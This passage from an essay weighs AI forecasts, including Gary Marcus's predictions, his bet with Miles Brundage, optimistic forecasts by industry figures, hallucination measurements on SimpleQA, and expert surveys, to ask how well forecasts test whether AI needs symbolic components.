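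The same review contains 25 forecasts for 2025, grouped by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. But most of the 17 were forecasts that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, or that a dramatic change wouldn't happen, such as AI replacing a tenth or more of the workforce. Anyone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have scored about as well. Only four of the 17 were mainly about reliability, and none of those included a number. He gave only medium confidence to a riskier forecast, that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall.

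For 2026, Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would not arrive that year or the next. He also thought household robots would remain mostly demonstrations, and he expected more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI. LeCun's new company fits the prediction about world models. Marcus called 2025 the year of the "peak bubble" but wrote that AI companies' valuations might rise before they fell, and they did keep rising in 2026. He expected his 2026 list to be less accurate than the previous one because the field had become more open to new ideas.

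In June 2025, Marcus titled his essay on the Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi "A knockout blow for LLMs" (large language models). Its main conclusion, which he repeated in 2026, was that such models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". That is sensible for puzzles with a known solution method, and many supporters of language models would agree. But the title exaggerated what the study showed. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that a language model without tools had solved five olympiad problems.

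### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also offered bets. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, but Musk did not accept. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet with much more detailed terms. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They include:

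- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh;
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases;
- reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- writing Pulitzer-caliber books;
- making Nobel-caliber discoveries;
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds. On those stakes alone, Brundage should accept only if he puts the probability of success, p, above the level at which

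$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p)$$

The bet favors Marcus if he thinks AI's chance of success is below 10/11, or 91 percent, so the odds don't reveal his own estimate. Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so they are betting on who chooses the charity.

The bet's terms are much better than those of most forecasts in this dispute. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, and each task must be feasible for roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. For the mathematical task, a later clarification suggests that the system should translate 20 out of 20 papers. But a winning system may use any architecture, so a hybrid could win the bet for Brundage. The result will therefore provide good evidence about capability and some about reliability, but almost none about whether AI needs symbols.

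Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor scored this prediction as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by then.

### Forecasts from the other side

People who expect rapid progress have often been wrong too. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. According to Marcus, it had not replaced any radiologists by 2022. The next table lists more recent forecasts. Taylor collected all of them except the two about hallucination, though the judgment on Schrittwieser's forecast is based on METR's later results.

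| Kind and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind: hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | Wrong |
| Reliability, 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: in a year and a half to two years, hallucination will be so much better that people stop talking about it | Much better, but people still talk about it |
| Capability, 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly wrong |
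| Capability, 2024 | Aidan McLau, an AI developer: a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025 | Did not happen in 2025 |
| Adoption, 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Wrong by the deadline, in Taylor's judgment |
| Capability, 2025 | Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher: models will work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Right for a 50 percent chance of success, wrong for 80 percent |

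The forecasts about hallucination are relevant to the claim that symbolic components are useful, because symbolic checks would help less if models rarely made things up. The other forecasts have little bearing on whether AI needs symbolic components, since a system with symbolic tools could fulfill any of them.

McLau's forecast was wrong about timing, but it was less far-fetched than it seemed. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems, and to have formalized the proof in Lean. Whether Schrittwieser's forecast came true depends on how much reliability "work" implies. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent time horizon, as measured by METR, had passed eight hours, but its 80 percent horizon had not.

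Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress. She warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. She also scored a forecast of her own that had underestimated progress. In 2023, she expected that language models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025, but reasoning models learned to solve it.

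People on both sides often grade their own forecasts. The team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, graded its own in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026). Even an outside grader has to choose how to interpret a forecast. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI around 2027. The writer marks one forecast down on a broad reading but acknowledges that it remains true on a narrower one.

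### Measuring hallucination

The forecasts by Suleyman and Altman reached their deadlines in 2025, so measurements from that year are the right test. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models, without web search, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

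Hallucination had not been largely eliminated, at least on this test. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary conversation. Newer and larger models, or models that can search, should do better. But the Stanford tests of legal research products showed in 2024 that even a tool that retrieves documents can invent things.

The same model can have several hallucination rates on the same test, depending on which questions are counted. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26 percent of all the questions, 54 percent of those it chose to answer (26 out of 48), and 33 percent of those it either got wrong or declined (26 out of 78). A company could truthfully publish any of these figures, so a forecast about hallucination needs to specify which rate it uses, along with the questions and the tools the model can use.

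The newer model made about a third as many errors mainly because it declined to answer much more often, not because it answered more questions correctly. This is some evidence that hallucination can be reduced without a symbolic component, though OpenAI has not published enough about the training to establish exactly why the errors fell. Suleyman had expected models to learn when to say "I don't know" or consult a tool or database. If he had been right, the result might still have depended partly on symbolic components.

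### Surveys of experts

Surveys avoid relying on one bold forecaster, but their results depend on the wording. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 percent considered it unlikely or very unlikely. This supports Marcus on scaling, but respondents may have disagreed about whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models, or language models with tools. People who chose to answer may also have differed from those who didn't, and many at the companies doing the scaling would probably have answered differently.

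The wording of a question can greatly affect forecasts. In a larger survey in 2023, researchers at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is essentially a collection of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer.

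Neither question was about reliability. Whether a respondent expected AGI in 2047 or much later doesn't show whether they thought it would need symbolic components.

Forecasts are easier to score when they attach probabilities to specific tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, including mathematics and video games. It gives about an 80 percent chance that AI would be able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance for each harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should be able to do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. A better result would mean that the writer had underestimated AI. The writer delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, which is another possible source of error.

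A similar forecast about symbols might give the probability that, by a certain date, a language model without tools will get fewer than 1 percent of a new set of tax calculations wrong. A second forecast could cover the same model with a calculator and a program that checks the tax rules. Marcus and his opponents would probably give quite different probabilities for the first forecast. Comparing the model's error rates with and without these tools would show how much the symbolic components had helped.
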